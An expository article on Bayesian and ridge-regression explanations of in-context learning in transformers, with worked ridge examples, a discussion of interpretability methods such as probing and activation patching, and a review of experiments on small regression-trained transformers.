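# Bayesian and Ridge-Regression Accounts of In-Context Learning in Transformers: What They Show About Internal Mechanism

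## What in-context learning is, and two ways to explain it

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to perform a new task from examples in its input while its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, stay fixed. Large language models made this ability famous because they can translate, classify or continue a pattern after a few demonstrations in a prompt. Most research on it concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Since 2021, a series of papers has reported that transformers predict from examples much as a Bayesian reasoner would, or much like ridge regression, a standard statistical method. The match is often close, but it is less clear what it shows about the computation inside the network, since quite different internal procedures can produce the same answers.

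A prompt might read 1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 → ?, where the two finished pairs are the context and the 3 is the query, the new item whose answer the network must predict. A network that answers 6 here, as most people would, and 9 after the pairs 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, has adapted to each task without any change to its weights. The context does not fully determine the answer, though. "Raise two to the power of the input" fits the first prompt's pairs as well as "double the input" does, and it gives 8. The network's answer therefore depends partly on which rules its training made likely.

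Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. They typically put 10 to 100 worked examples into the input and did not update the weights. GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent of the TriviaQA trivia questions correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0 percent with one example and 71.2 percent with several. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises a pattern from its training.

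Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes in-context learning as $\hat y = T_\theta(C, x_\star)$, where a network $T$ with fixed weights $\theta$ maps a context $C$ and a query $x_\star$ to a prediction $\hat y$. The weights hold a general procedure, and whatever the network extracts from the prompt must be in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing that input.

### The parts of a transformer

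A transformer cuts its input into tokens and turns each one into a vector. In a language model the tokens are words or pieces of words; in a small network for regression experiments a token may be a whole list of input numbers. Each token position then keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

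$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{attention}_k + \text{feed-forward}_k\right),$$

leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity. Here $h_0$ holds the initial token vectors. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask what each part contributed to it.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head computes three vectors at every position $i$: a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. (The query vector is a piece of machinery and has nothing to do with the query at the end of the prompt.) The head compares the query vector at one position with the keys at the others and averages the values accordingly:

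$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_r \exp(q_i\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. If two positions have scaled scores of 2 and 0, they receive weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. Language models also apply a mask, so that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. They multiply the position's vector by a matrix, apply a simple nonlinear function and multiply the result by a second matrix. In the number prompt, then, only attention can move information about the earlier pairs to the query's position, where feed-forward layers can transform it.

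The architecture itself rules out very little. Zhao explains that, with suitable encodings, a transformer can approximate any continuous rule that maps a context and a query to a prediction, provided the inputs stay within a bounded range. Zhao treats this as a possibility result, meaning that suitable weights exist but training is not guaranteed to find them.

### Why training rewards the Bayesian answer

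A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before any data, and updates it to a posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data. Suppose that doubling has a prior probability of 0.9 and the power rule 0.1. Both fit the two pairs perfectly, so the posterior is also 0.9 and 0.1, and the Bayesian prediction for the query is 6 with probability 0.9 and 8 with probability 0.1. A third pair, 4 → 8, would eliminate the power rule, which gives 16. The prediction that results from averaging over all hypotheses, each weighted by its probability given the context, is the posterior predictive distribution. For a task variable $\theta$, context $c$ and query $x$ it is

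$$p(y\mid x,c)=\int \underbrace{p(\theta\mid c)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{p(y\mid x,\theta)}_{\text{prediction}}\;d\theta .$$

A standard training procedure has exactly this distribution as its best possible result. For every training example, a program draws a task $\theta$ from some distribution $\pi$, generates a context from that task, and adds a query with its true answer $y$. The network returns a probability $q(y\mid x,c)$ for each possible answer and incurs the log loss, $-\log q(y\mid x,c)$, on the true one. Now fix one context and one query. Across all the tasks that could have produced that context, the true answer follows $p(y\mid x,c)$, so the average loss is

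$$-\sum_y p(y\mid x,c)\log q(y\mid x,c) = -\sum_y p\log p+\sum_y p\log\frac{p}{q}.$$

The network does not affect the first term on the right. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when $q=p$. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the posterior predictive distribution, with $\pi$ as the prior. In the number example, putting 0.9 on 6 and 0.1 on 8 gives an average loss of 0.33 (with natural logarithms), while an overconfident 0.99 on 6 gives 0.47.

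The derivation does not involve attention, layers or any other feature of the network's architecture. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, give the proof in much this form and call the result "architecture-agnostic". The result holds in the limit of unlimited data and a network flexible enough to express the target function, so it does not show how close a particular network gets. The prior is the mix of tasks in training, which researchers can write down for a laboratory task but not for a language model trained on web text.

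*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) turned the same fact into a method. Its prior-data fitted networks train on artificial datasets drawn from a prior that the designer chooses, then approximate Bayesian prediction on new data in a single forward pass. Regression experiments often use squared error instead of log loss. The best single prediction is then the mean of the posterior predictive distribution, because the mean minimises expected squared error.

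### Ridge regression as a Bayesian answer

For one family of tasks that mean has a simple formula. Let each task be a linear rule with coefficients $w$, and let the program draw every coefficient from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. The outputs are $y_i=x_i\cdot w+\text{noise}$, where the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. Stack the context inputs as rows of a matrix $X$ and the outputs in a vector $y$. By Bayes' rule the logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

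$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2-\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

Multiplying by $-2\sigma^2$ gives

$$\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2},$$

and minimising this expression is ridge regression: least-squares fitting with a penalty on large coefficients. Its solution is $\hat w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$. A posterior whose logarithm is quadratic is Gaussian, and a Gaussian has its peak at its mean, so $\hat w$ is the posterior mean and $x_\star\cdot\hat w$ is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution.

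The penalty is the noise variance divided by the prior variance, so the estimate shrinks more toward zero when the data are noisier or the prior is more concentrated on small coefficients. For the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the estimated slope is $10/(5+\lambda)$. If the noise and prior variances are equal, then $\lambda=1$, the slope is 1.67, and the prediction at 3 is 5. If the noise variance is a hundredth of the prior variance, then $\lambda=0.01$ and the prediction is 5.99. Under a different prior, such as one in which most coefficients are exactly zero, ridge regression no longer gives the Bayesian answer.

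### What a match is worth as evidence

Log-loss training rewards Bayesian outputs however the network computes them, so observing such outputs is weak evidence about the mechanism behind them. Suppose that, after successful training, one candidate mechanism would produce near-Bayesian outputs with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.90. By Bayes' rule, observing near-Bayesian outputs multiplies the odds in favor of the first mechanism by only about 1.06.

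Agarwal and colleagues take a close match between a network's uncertainty and the exact posterior's, together with the theorem, as "strong evidence for Bayesian computation". They specify that their claim is about the input-output function, and the evidence for that claim is strong. But the theorem weakens the inference about the network's internal steps, since it predicts the same output from any network that trains well. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that prior-data fitted networks approximate the predictive distribution directly, without constructing a posterior over the hidden task variables. The integral over $\theta$ in the formula can therefore mislead readers about what the network computes internally.

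An experiment by Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, illustrates that networks can perform the same task with very different weights. Three one-layer transformers, differing only in their random seeds, learned to predict the next state of one fixed four-state random process. (This was ordinary learning in the weights, not in-context learning.) All three came close to the best achievable accuracy, yet their weights had almost no similarity. In each network, Schiffman found a three-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional hidden state that was sufficient for the task. These subspaces lay in nearly perpendicular directions but carried almost the same information, with correlations near 0.99 after a change of coordinates. Internal measurements were needed to find both the differences and this shared structure.

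### Levels of explanation

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that any information-processing system can be studied at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to neural networks. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. In bird flight, for example, aerodynamics is at the computational level, flapping or soaring is at the algorithmic level, and muscle and feathers are at the implementation level.

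The claim that a transformer's output on linear regression equals the ridge prediction is a computational-level claim. Whether the network solves the equations exactly or approaches the solution by repeated correction is an algorithmic question. Which heads and layers carry out the computation, and at which token positions, is an implementation question. Bayesian vocabulary does not by itself show which level a claim is about, because, as *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) notes, a formalism is not tied to a particular level. "The transformer performs Bayesian inference" may mean that its outputs fit Bayes' rule, or that it stores a posterior and updates it with each example. Disputes over the sentence often arise because speakers mean different things by it.

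A functional analysis describes which input-output function a network computes, but not the steps inside it. A mechanism consists of the network's internal parts, the quantities they carry and the causal steps that produce the output, so it covers both of Marr's lower levels. This definition follows philosophy of science, where a mechanistic explanation describes the organised entities and activities responsible for a phenomenon, as Millière and Buckner (2024) summarise it in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*.

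Functional analyses can be very useful. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models a transformer's predictions as a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors, and this average forecasts the transformer's behaviour throughout training without access to its weights. Ku and colleagues add that a Bayesian model helps even when a system fits it only roughly, because departures from the ideal show which behaviour needs an explanation at another level.

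*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls a sharp split between behavioural and mechanistic approaches misleading at best. Behaviour can rule out some mechanisms. For example, a network that answers 5 to the number prompt cannot just be copying an output from the context. But behaviour usually leaves several possible mechanisms, and distinguishing them requires looking inside the network.

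### Probes, ablation and activation patching

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read a quantity out of a network's activations, such as the ridge coefficients $\hat w$ from the residual stream at the last token. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes on random representations, because a powerful probe can compute the quantity itself. That risk is high here because the coefficients are a function of the context, so a flexible probe can compute them from any activation that preserves the context pairs.

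Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to an average value, then measures how much performance drops. A large drop indicates that the network needs the component. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that zeroing can create disruptions that never occur in normal operation, and the drop then exaggerates the component's role. A result with no drop is also ambiguous, because another component may carry the same information.

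In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one internal activation from the first run into the second, and measures the change in the output. Suppose the first prompt contains the doubling pairs with the query 3, and the second contains the tripling pairs, 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, with the query 5. Without patching, the second run gives 15. If the copied activation encodes the slope, the patched output should be 10. If it encodes only the answer to the first prompt, the output should be 6. A probe for the slope could succeed in either case, because dividing that answer by the query, 3, gives the slope.

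Patching tests whether an activation is sufficient to shift the output, and ablation tests whether a component is necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that the two can disagree when several components each carry enough signal to flip a decision. Patching any one of them flips the decision, but deleting any one changes nothing. Schiffman observed this kind of redundancy growing during training. He took transformers that had learned addition modulo 53 and trained them further with a penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed stable, but the number he had to remove to reduce performance to chance rose sharply. Neither method alone recovers an algorithm. Recovering one requires predicting each intermediate quantity and making a matching intervention on the network, an approach that causal abstraction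 formalizes.

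## One ridge prediction computed four ways

Suppose the context contains two examples, $x_1=(1,0)$ with $y_1=1$ and $x_2=(1,1)$ with $y_2=3$, and the query is $x_\star=(2,1)$. The noise and prior variances are equal, so the ridge penalty $\lambda$ is 1. Every exact method of ridge regression predicts 3 for this query, but the methods compute different intermediate quantities.

### Solving for weights or for examples

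The ridge formula $\hat w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$ works in weight space: it solves for one coefficient per input dimension. It starts by summing products over the examples,

$$X^\top X+I=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^\top y=\begin{pmatrix}4\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights then solve $3w_1+w_2=4$ and $w_1+2w_2=3$, which gives $\hat w=(1,1)$ and a prediction of $2\cdot 1+1\cdot 1=3$. The query is used only in the final dot product, so another query on the same context takes almost no extra computation.

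Another closed form works in example space and never produces a weight vector. It rests on the identity $X^\top(XX^\top+\lambda I)=(X^\top X+\lambda I)X^\top$. Moving the two bracketed matrices to opposite sides turns the ridge prediction into

$$\hat y_\star=\sum_i \alpha_i\,(x_i\cdot x_\star),\qquad \alpha=(XX^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}y .$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ holds the dot products between pairs of examples. Here $XX^\top+I$ has rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,3)$, and solving $(XX^\top+I)\alpha=y$ gives $\alpha=(0,1)$. The query's dot products with the two examples are 2 and 3, so the prediction is $0\cdot 2+1\cdot 3=3$.

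Each coefficient $\alpha_i$ also equals the error that the ridge fit leaves on example $i$, divided by $\lambda$. With $\hat w=(1,1)$, the fit is exact on the first example and misses the second by 1. Reading $\alpha$ out of a network's activations therefore does not show that the network works in example space, because a network that stores weights and computes its errors on the examples would contain the same numbers.

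### Updating step by step

Ridge regression can also take in the examples one at a time. This method keeps running weights $w$, which start at zero, and a matrix $P$, which starts at $I/\lambda$. For each example it computes

$$g=\frac{Px_i}{1+x_i\cdot Px_i},\qquad w\leftarrow w+g\,(y_i-x_i\cdot w),\qquad P\leftarrow P-g\,(Px_i)^\top .$$

The update of $P$ is the Sherman–Morrison formula, which adjusts a matrix inverse when one example arrives. After the first example the weights are $(0.5,0)$, the ridge solution for that example alone. They predict 0.5 for the second example, whose true output is 3, so the error is 2.5. Adding 2.5 times $g=(0.2,0.4)$ brings the weights to $(1,1)$. In the opposite order, the weights reach $(1,1)$ after one example and the other leaves them unchanged. The order therefore affects the intermediate states but not the final weights.

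Gradient descent starts from $w=0$ and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the ridge objective. With a step size of 0.4 on half the objective, the update is $w\leftarrow w-0.4\,[(X^\top X+I)w-X^\top y]$.

| Steps | Weights | Prediction at the query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.6, 1.2) | 4.4 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.8) | 2.4 |
| 3 | (1.12, 1.04) | 3.28 |
| 4 | (0.96, 0.96) | 2.88 |

Gradient descent's prediction oscillates around the ridge answer of 3, and its error shrinks fivefold every two steps. It never reaches 3 exactly, but it gets arbitrarily close with enough steps.

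### Memory and depth

For $n$ examples with $d$ input dimensions, and leaving out the context itself, the four methods need roughly the following.

| Method | Intermediate quantities | Working memory | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight space | $X^\top X+\lambda I$, $X^\top y$, weights | about $d^2$ numbers | one parallel sum over the examples, then a $d\times d$ system |
| Example space | dot products between examples, coefficients, similarities to the query | about $n^2$ numbers | one parallel comparison of all pairs, then an $n\times n$ system |
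| One example at a time | running weights and the matrix $P$ | about $d^2$ numbers | $n$ updates in sequence |
| Gradient descent | running weights, errors on the examples | about $d+n$ numbers | one update per step, with more steps for higher accuracy |

With 100 input dimensions and 20 examples, the weight-space matrix has 10,000 entries, the example-space matrix has 400, and gradient descent stores 100 weights and 20 errors. A transformer has to fit these quantities into its residual stream. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, proved that a constant number of layers is enough for one gradient step on one example or one Sherman–Morrison update. The hidden size in their proof grows like $d$ for the gradient step and like $d^2$ for the Sherman–Morrison update. Repeating either update $n$ times takes $n$ times as many layers.

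### Why outputs cannot tell the methods apart

For these inputs and this query, every exact method computes $0.6\,y_1+0.8\,y_2$, so raising $y_2$ from 3 to 4 raises every exact prediction by 0.8, to 3.8. The internal changes differ between methods. The weights become $(1.2,1.4)$ in weight space, and the coefficients become $(-0.2,1.4)$ in example space. The one-at-a-time method still passes through $(0.5,0)$, then corrects an error of 3.5 instead of 2.5. The exact methods' predictions are algebraically identical for every context and query, so comparing them on more prompts does not help tell the methods apart.

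The same limit applies to more elaborate behavioral measures. Akyürek and colleagues compare a transformer with a textbook algorithm by the average squared difference between their predictions, and they state that this measures agreement in outputs regardless of the underlying algorithm. They also fit a linear rule to the network's predictions on many queries to find the weights its behavior implies. For the example-space method, this procedure would return $(1,1)$, a weight vector that the method never computes.

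The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet et al., 2026) places weak equivalence at Marr's computational level and strong equivalence at the algorithmic level. A perfect match between a transformer's predictions and those of ridge regression establishes only weak equivalence.

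### What can separate them

A real network is finite and inexact, and its errors give information about its mechanism that exact outputs would not. For example, a network with only enough layers for three gradient steps would predict 3.28 instead of 3, and raising $y_2$ to 4 would shift its prediction by 0.88. The shift would be 1.2 after one step and 0.64 after two. A researcher can look for these differences without inspecting the network's internals.

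However, the signature depends on details that a network may learn, such as step sizes. In this example, two gradient steps with sizes of about 0.276 and 0.724 reach exactly $(1,1)$. Those sizes suit this context and would fail on others, so testing varied contexts would reveal that the network relies on them.

Reading a prediction from each layer gives more evidence. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) retrained the output map for every layer and compared the sequence of predictions with the successive steps of known algorithms. These included gradient descent and the iterative Newton method, which improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $A$ by $M\leftarrow 2M-MAM$. In the worked example, $A=X^\top X+I$. Starting from $M=0.4I$, one Newton iteration gives the same weights as two gradient steps,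 two iterations match four steps, and three match eight. The predictions after these iterations are 2.4, 2.88 and 2.995. A single layer with weights $(0.8,0.8)$ fits both accounts, and only the rate of progress over several layers distinguishes them.

Numerical error can also be evidence against a candidate algorithm. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with up to 64 layers on noise-free problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns. The mean squared error stalled near $10^{-8}$ and differed very little between 32 and 64 layers. Gradient descent kept improving until it reached the limits of the computer's arithmetic, where its error was almost a million times smaller.

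The contrast was stronger for inputs outside the training range. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the scale of the targets by ten, the error of a 12-layer transformer grew by a factor of $10^8$, while gradient descent with a fixed number of steps kept the same order of accuracy. A ridge prediction is linear in the outputs, so multiplying both outputs in the worked example by ten gives a prediction of exactly 30. The squared error of a procedure with constant relative error would grow only a hundredfold.

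Liu and colleagues conclude that the transformers were not running standard numerical algorithms. Their results rule out a faithful implementation that works at any scale, but not an approximate one that works only near the training data. The distinction matters because gradient descent depends on multiplication, and they also proved that a single layer with one softmax attention head cannot square a number exactly for all inputs.

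Intervening on the internal state separates the methods most directly. Suppose a researcher resets the running weights to zero partway through. Gradient descent still approaches a prediction of 3. The one-at-a-time method, reset after the first example with $P$ left intact, ends with weights $(0.6,1.2)$ and predicts 2.4.

### Why "the same algorithm" needs a level of description

Interventions help only after a researcher has decided which internal states count as the running weights. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) prove what goes wrong without that decision. Their Theorem E.1 concerns two networks that give identical outputs on every input of a task. Each network has a circuit, which is a graph of internal variables and the functions linking them that reproduces the network's output. A coarser graph is an abstraction of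 a circuit if it preserves the effects of interventions. The theorem gives three ways to make the two networks match.

1. Each circuit has an abstraction, and the two abstractions translate into each other one to one. The proof describes each network as a single step from input to output. For the four ridge methods this description is "context and query in, ridge prediction out", and it fits them all.
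2. There is a third network with the same outputs whose circuit has both original circuits as abstractions. The proof runs the two in parallel and averages their results. A network that ran the weight-space and example-space methods side by side would output $(3+3)/2=3$, and "it solves for weights" and "it solves for example coefficients" would both be correct descriptions.
3. If each circuit has an unused variable, one that never affects the output, the two circuits themselves translate into each other one to one. The proof relies on the fact that a single real number can encode several. Alternating the digits of 0.12 and 0.34, for instance, gives 0.1324. An unused variable therefore has room for all the other working quantities.

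Sun and Toneva do not require circuits to be minimal, because finding a minimal circuit is computationally intractable, so a circuit with unused variables is an ordinary case. If two networks count as having the same interpretation whenever they match at some level of description, then any two networks that compute the same function have the same interpretation. Saying that a transformer runs gradient descent would then add nothing to saying that it predicts like ridge regression. Sun and Toneva conclude that an interpretation must specify a fixed set of variables and restrict the allowed mappings from the network to those variables.

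Other work found the same ambiguity in practice. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports small-scale experiments in which several circuits reproduced one network's behavior without error and several algorithms passed every intervention test. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm that has the same outputs if the mappings between them can be arbitrarily complex. They also trained flexible mappings on language models with random weights, using the task of completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. The mappings reached 100 percent agreement with the proposed algorithm under intervention although these models cannot do the task, so the structure came from the mappings.

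### How the candidates narrow

Sutter and colleagues note that the triviality disappears if researchers allow only linear mappings, but this restriction can miss quantities that a network encodes non-linearly. They see no principled rule for balancing a mapping's complexity against its accuracy.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the permissive definition as a minimal notion of implementing an algorithm, because even a contorted mapping gives a researcher control over the network. But they deny that every such implementation explains anything. They argue that a good explanation should predict what the network does on inputs that weren't used to find the mapping, which a contorted mapping is unlikely to do. They also favor simple, general algorithms because, they argue, networks tend to learn compressible solutions. For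 ridge regression, prediction is a more useful criterion than simplicity, since all four methods fit in a few lines.

Sun and Toneva showed that comparing networks at a fixed level of description can recover distinctions that outputs hide. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. For each procedure they generated 100 transformers with different sizes and weights, all at least 96 percent accurate. They compared the networks' internal representations, allowing only linear maps between them. Their score runs from 0, when representations clearly differ, to 1, when the test cannot distinguish them. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding. Sun and Toneva built the networks from known algorithms, so the experiment validates the comparison but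 does not show how to identify an unknown algorithm.

A trained network's architecture narrows the possible methods further, because its size is fixed, while Theorem E.1 allows networks of any size. Akyürek and colleagues found that transformers came close to ridge-like solutions with a hidden size of 16 for 8-dimensional problems and 32 for 16-dimensional ones. The matrix $P$ has 36 distinct entries in 8 dimensions and 136 in 16. Networks that small cannot store $P$ at one token position with one entry per hidden dimension, which counts against the textbook form of the one-at-a-time method. They could still spread the matrix over several positions.

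Depth constrains the possible algorithms more tightly. The number of gradient steps needed grows with the condition number, the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the matrix to be inverted. In the worked example the ratio is about 2.6, and nine steps cut the error in the weights a thousandfold. At a ratio of 100, the same reduction can take about 345 steps even with the best fixed step size, while Newton's method needs 9 iterations. A 12-layer network that solves such problems accurately is therefore not running plain gradient descent at one step per layer. It may not be running Newton's method either, since Fu and colleagues point to later work on a variant of gradient descent that approximates the inverse implicitly and converges at a similar rate. When the condition number is low, gradient descent remains a candidate even at modest depth. *Transformers as Statisticians*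 (2023) gives a gradient-descent construction that predicts near-optimally with only logarithmically many layers.

A very shallow network has few ways to compute the prediction. At one gradient step per layer, two layers have room for only two steps. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, studied a transformer with two layers, two heads and four numbers per token position, with the softmax removed from its attention. The task was to fit a line through points with one input variable, where the exact slope is the covariance of inputs and outputs divided by the variance of the inputs. This attention can multiply and add but not divide, so Hagiwara built a solution in which layer normalization, which rescales each position's vector by its own spread, does the division. The first layer subtracts the averages. The second computes the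 covariance and the variance and makes the vector's spread proportional to the variance.

Hagiwara trained such a network to output the least-squares prediction, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights toward zero, and the network mainly used the closed form. This result covers only one small architecture and one training recipe. The construction also needs many context examples, because attention includes the query in its average, and the resulting error shrinks only as the number of examples grows.

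## Small transformers trained on linear regression

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context*, trained transformers from scratch on artificial regression problems. Each training sequence lists random inputs and their outputs under a newly drawn linear rule $w$, in the form $x_1, w\cdot x_1, x_2, w\cdot x_2$ and so on. The network predicts every output from what comes before it, so one sequence trains it on contexts of every length. On rules it had not seen in training, the network was about as accurate as least squares, which is ridge regression with a penalty of zero. This setup is useful for studying mechanism because the researcher chooses the prior and can often calculate the exact Bayesian answer to a prompt.

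### Which estimator the outputs match

Akyürek and colleagues compared a transformer trained on linear regression with textbook estimators. Their main network had 16 layers, 4 attention heads and a hidden size of 512. It trained for 500,000 steps on noise-free problems with 8 input dimensions and 40 examples per context, with inputs and coefficients drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. They measured agreement in two ways. The squared prediction difference compares two predictors' answers to the same queries, and the implicit linear weight difference is the squared distance between the weight vectors those answers imply.

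The network differed from least squares by less than 0.01 on both measures, adjusted for the problem's dimension, at almost every context length. Nearest-neighbor averaging, a single step of gradient descent, and ridge regression with a positive penalty all matched the network less closely.

Short contexts are the most useful for distinguishing solvers, because eight or more noise-free examples determine the 8 coefficients and any competent solver then returns the same rule. With fewer examples, infinitely many rules fit. In two dimensions, the single example $x=(1,1)$, $y=2$ fits the weights $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(1,1)$ equally well. Least squares conventionally picks the shortest vector, $(1,1)$, and the network's predictions followed the same convention. With a Gaussian prior centered on zero, the posterior mean in this example is also $(1,1)$.

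Akyürek and colleagues then added noise to the outputs and varied the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the prior variance $\tau^2$. At every setting, the ridge penalty that best matched the network was the Bayes-optimal one, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. Any network that trains well should show this pattern, whatever its internal steps. The network does not need to estimate the noise if its level is the same throughout training, because the right penalty can then be a constant stored in the weights.

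### When no single ridge penalty is the Bayesian answer

A constant penalty can't be optimal for every context if the noise varies between contexts. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai and colleagues trained one transformer on contexts with a noise standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5, for which the Bayes-optimal penalties differ by a factor of 25. With 20 examples, the network came close to the best achievable error at both noise levels and beat ridge regression with any fixed penalty. Networks trained on only one level were near-optimal at that level and worse at the other. The effective penalty of the network trained on both levels must therefore depend on the context.

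Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, tested a prior under which ridge regression with a penalty toward zero is clearly wrong. In their 10-dimensional problems the first coefficient was either 3 or −3, with equal probability, and the others came from a standard Gaussian. The Bayesian prediction is then a weighted average,

$$\hat y=\beta_1\hat y_1+\beta_2\hat y_2,$$

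where $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ are the predictions under each value of the first coefficient and $\beta_1,\beta_2$ are the probabilities of those values given the context.

A two-dimensional version shows how far this is from ridge regression. Suppose the only example is $x=(1,1)$, $y=0.1$. If the first coefficient is 3, the second must be −2.9. If the first is −3, the second must be 3.1. The Gaussian prior makes −2.9 somewhat more likely than 3.1, so the probabilities of the two cases are about 0.65 and 0.35. The average weights are $(0.87,-0.77)$, whereas least squares gives $(0.05,0.05)$. For the query $(1,0)$, the average weights predict 0.87 and least squares predicts 0.05.

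Panwar and colleagues found that the transformer's errors almost exactly matched those of the Bayesian mixture, and that the weights implied by its predictions also matched at every context length. So the networks' predictions closely follow the Bayesian solution for their training distribution, and they resemble ridge regression only when that solution is ridge regression.

Bai and colleagues explain a transformer's adaptation as algorithm selection. They prove that a transformer can split the context, run ridge regression with several penalties on one part, and use the other part to choose among the results. Panwar and colleagues respond that a Bayesian predictor needs no separate selection step, because recognizing the task and solving it happen together in the weighted average.

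Their data count somewhat against the split-context version. Holding out examples reduces accuracy when examples are scarce, and the proof guarantees near-Bayesian error only for long contexts, whereas Panwar and colleagues saw a match at all lengths. But the mixture formula also describes a network that computes $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ separately, estimates the probabilities and combines them. The outputs alone cannot distinguish that network from one with no separate parts.

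Panwar and colleagues also changed the prior directly. They trained networks on sums of sine and cosine waves with up to 10 frequencies, then recovered the frequencies implied by the networks' predictions. When training represented all frequencies equally, a network shown two examples favored none of them. When low frequencies were more common in training, the network favored low frequencies at short contexts, and when high frequencies were more common, it favored high ones. Because the researchers set the training mixture, this is causal evidence that the training distribution controls how the network fills in missing information. They also saw departures from Bayesian prediction after training on a small number of tasks, but those concern a separate question, which of two Bayesian descriptions fits the network better.

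### Depth and the ridge-like phase

The close matches so far came from networks with 12 or more layers. Akyürek and colleagues also trained networks with 1 to 16 layers on noise-free data, choosing the best hidden size, number of heads and learning rate for each depth.

| Layers | Nearest estimator on the list |
|---|---|
| 1 | one step of gradient descent, but not a close match |
| 2 to 4 | ridge regression |
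| 8 or more | least squares |

Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer for noisy data, but all the networks were trained on the same noiseless distribution. They therefore had the same ideal prior, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ was zero, and the Bayesian answer was least squares at every depth. The ridge-like fit of the shallower networks in the middle row reflects limited computation rather than an assumption of noise.

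An unfinished computation can easily look like ridge regression. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights first fits the directions in which the inputs vary most. With a step size of 0.5, two steps recover 75 percent of the weight along a direction where $X^\top X$ has eigenvalue 1, but only about 10 percent where the eigenvalue is 0.1. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.3 recovers 77 and 25 percent. Both shrink the weights most along the directions in which the inputs vary least. Akyürek and colleagues measured only outputs in this experiment, so other kinds of truncated computation remain possible. "Nearest to ridge" also means only that the model was nearer to ridge than to the other estimators they tried.

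### Two proofs that a transformer can do ridge regression

Akyürek and colleagues carry out the Sherman–Morrison update of the matrix $P$ in a transformer using four operations, each of which fits in one layer: copying numbers from one token position to another, applying a linear map, multiplying matrices and dividing by a number. Attention does the copying, and layer normalization does the division, as it does in Hagiwara's two-layer network.

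Multiplication is harder, because a feed-forward layer has no product operation. The construction gets one from GeLU, a smooth nonlinear function that many transformers use in their feed-forward layers. For small $a$ and $b$,

$$ab\approx\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\bigl[\mathrm{GeLU}(a+b)-\mathrm{GeLU}(a)-\mathrm{GeLU}(b)\bigr].$$

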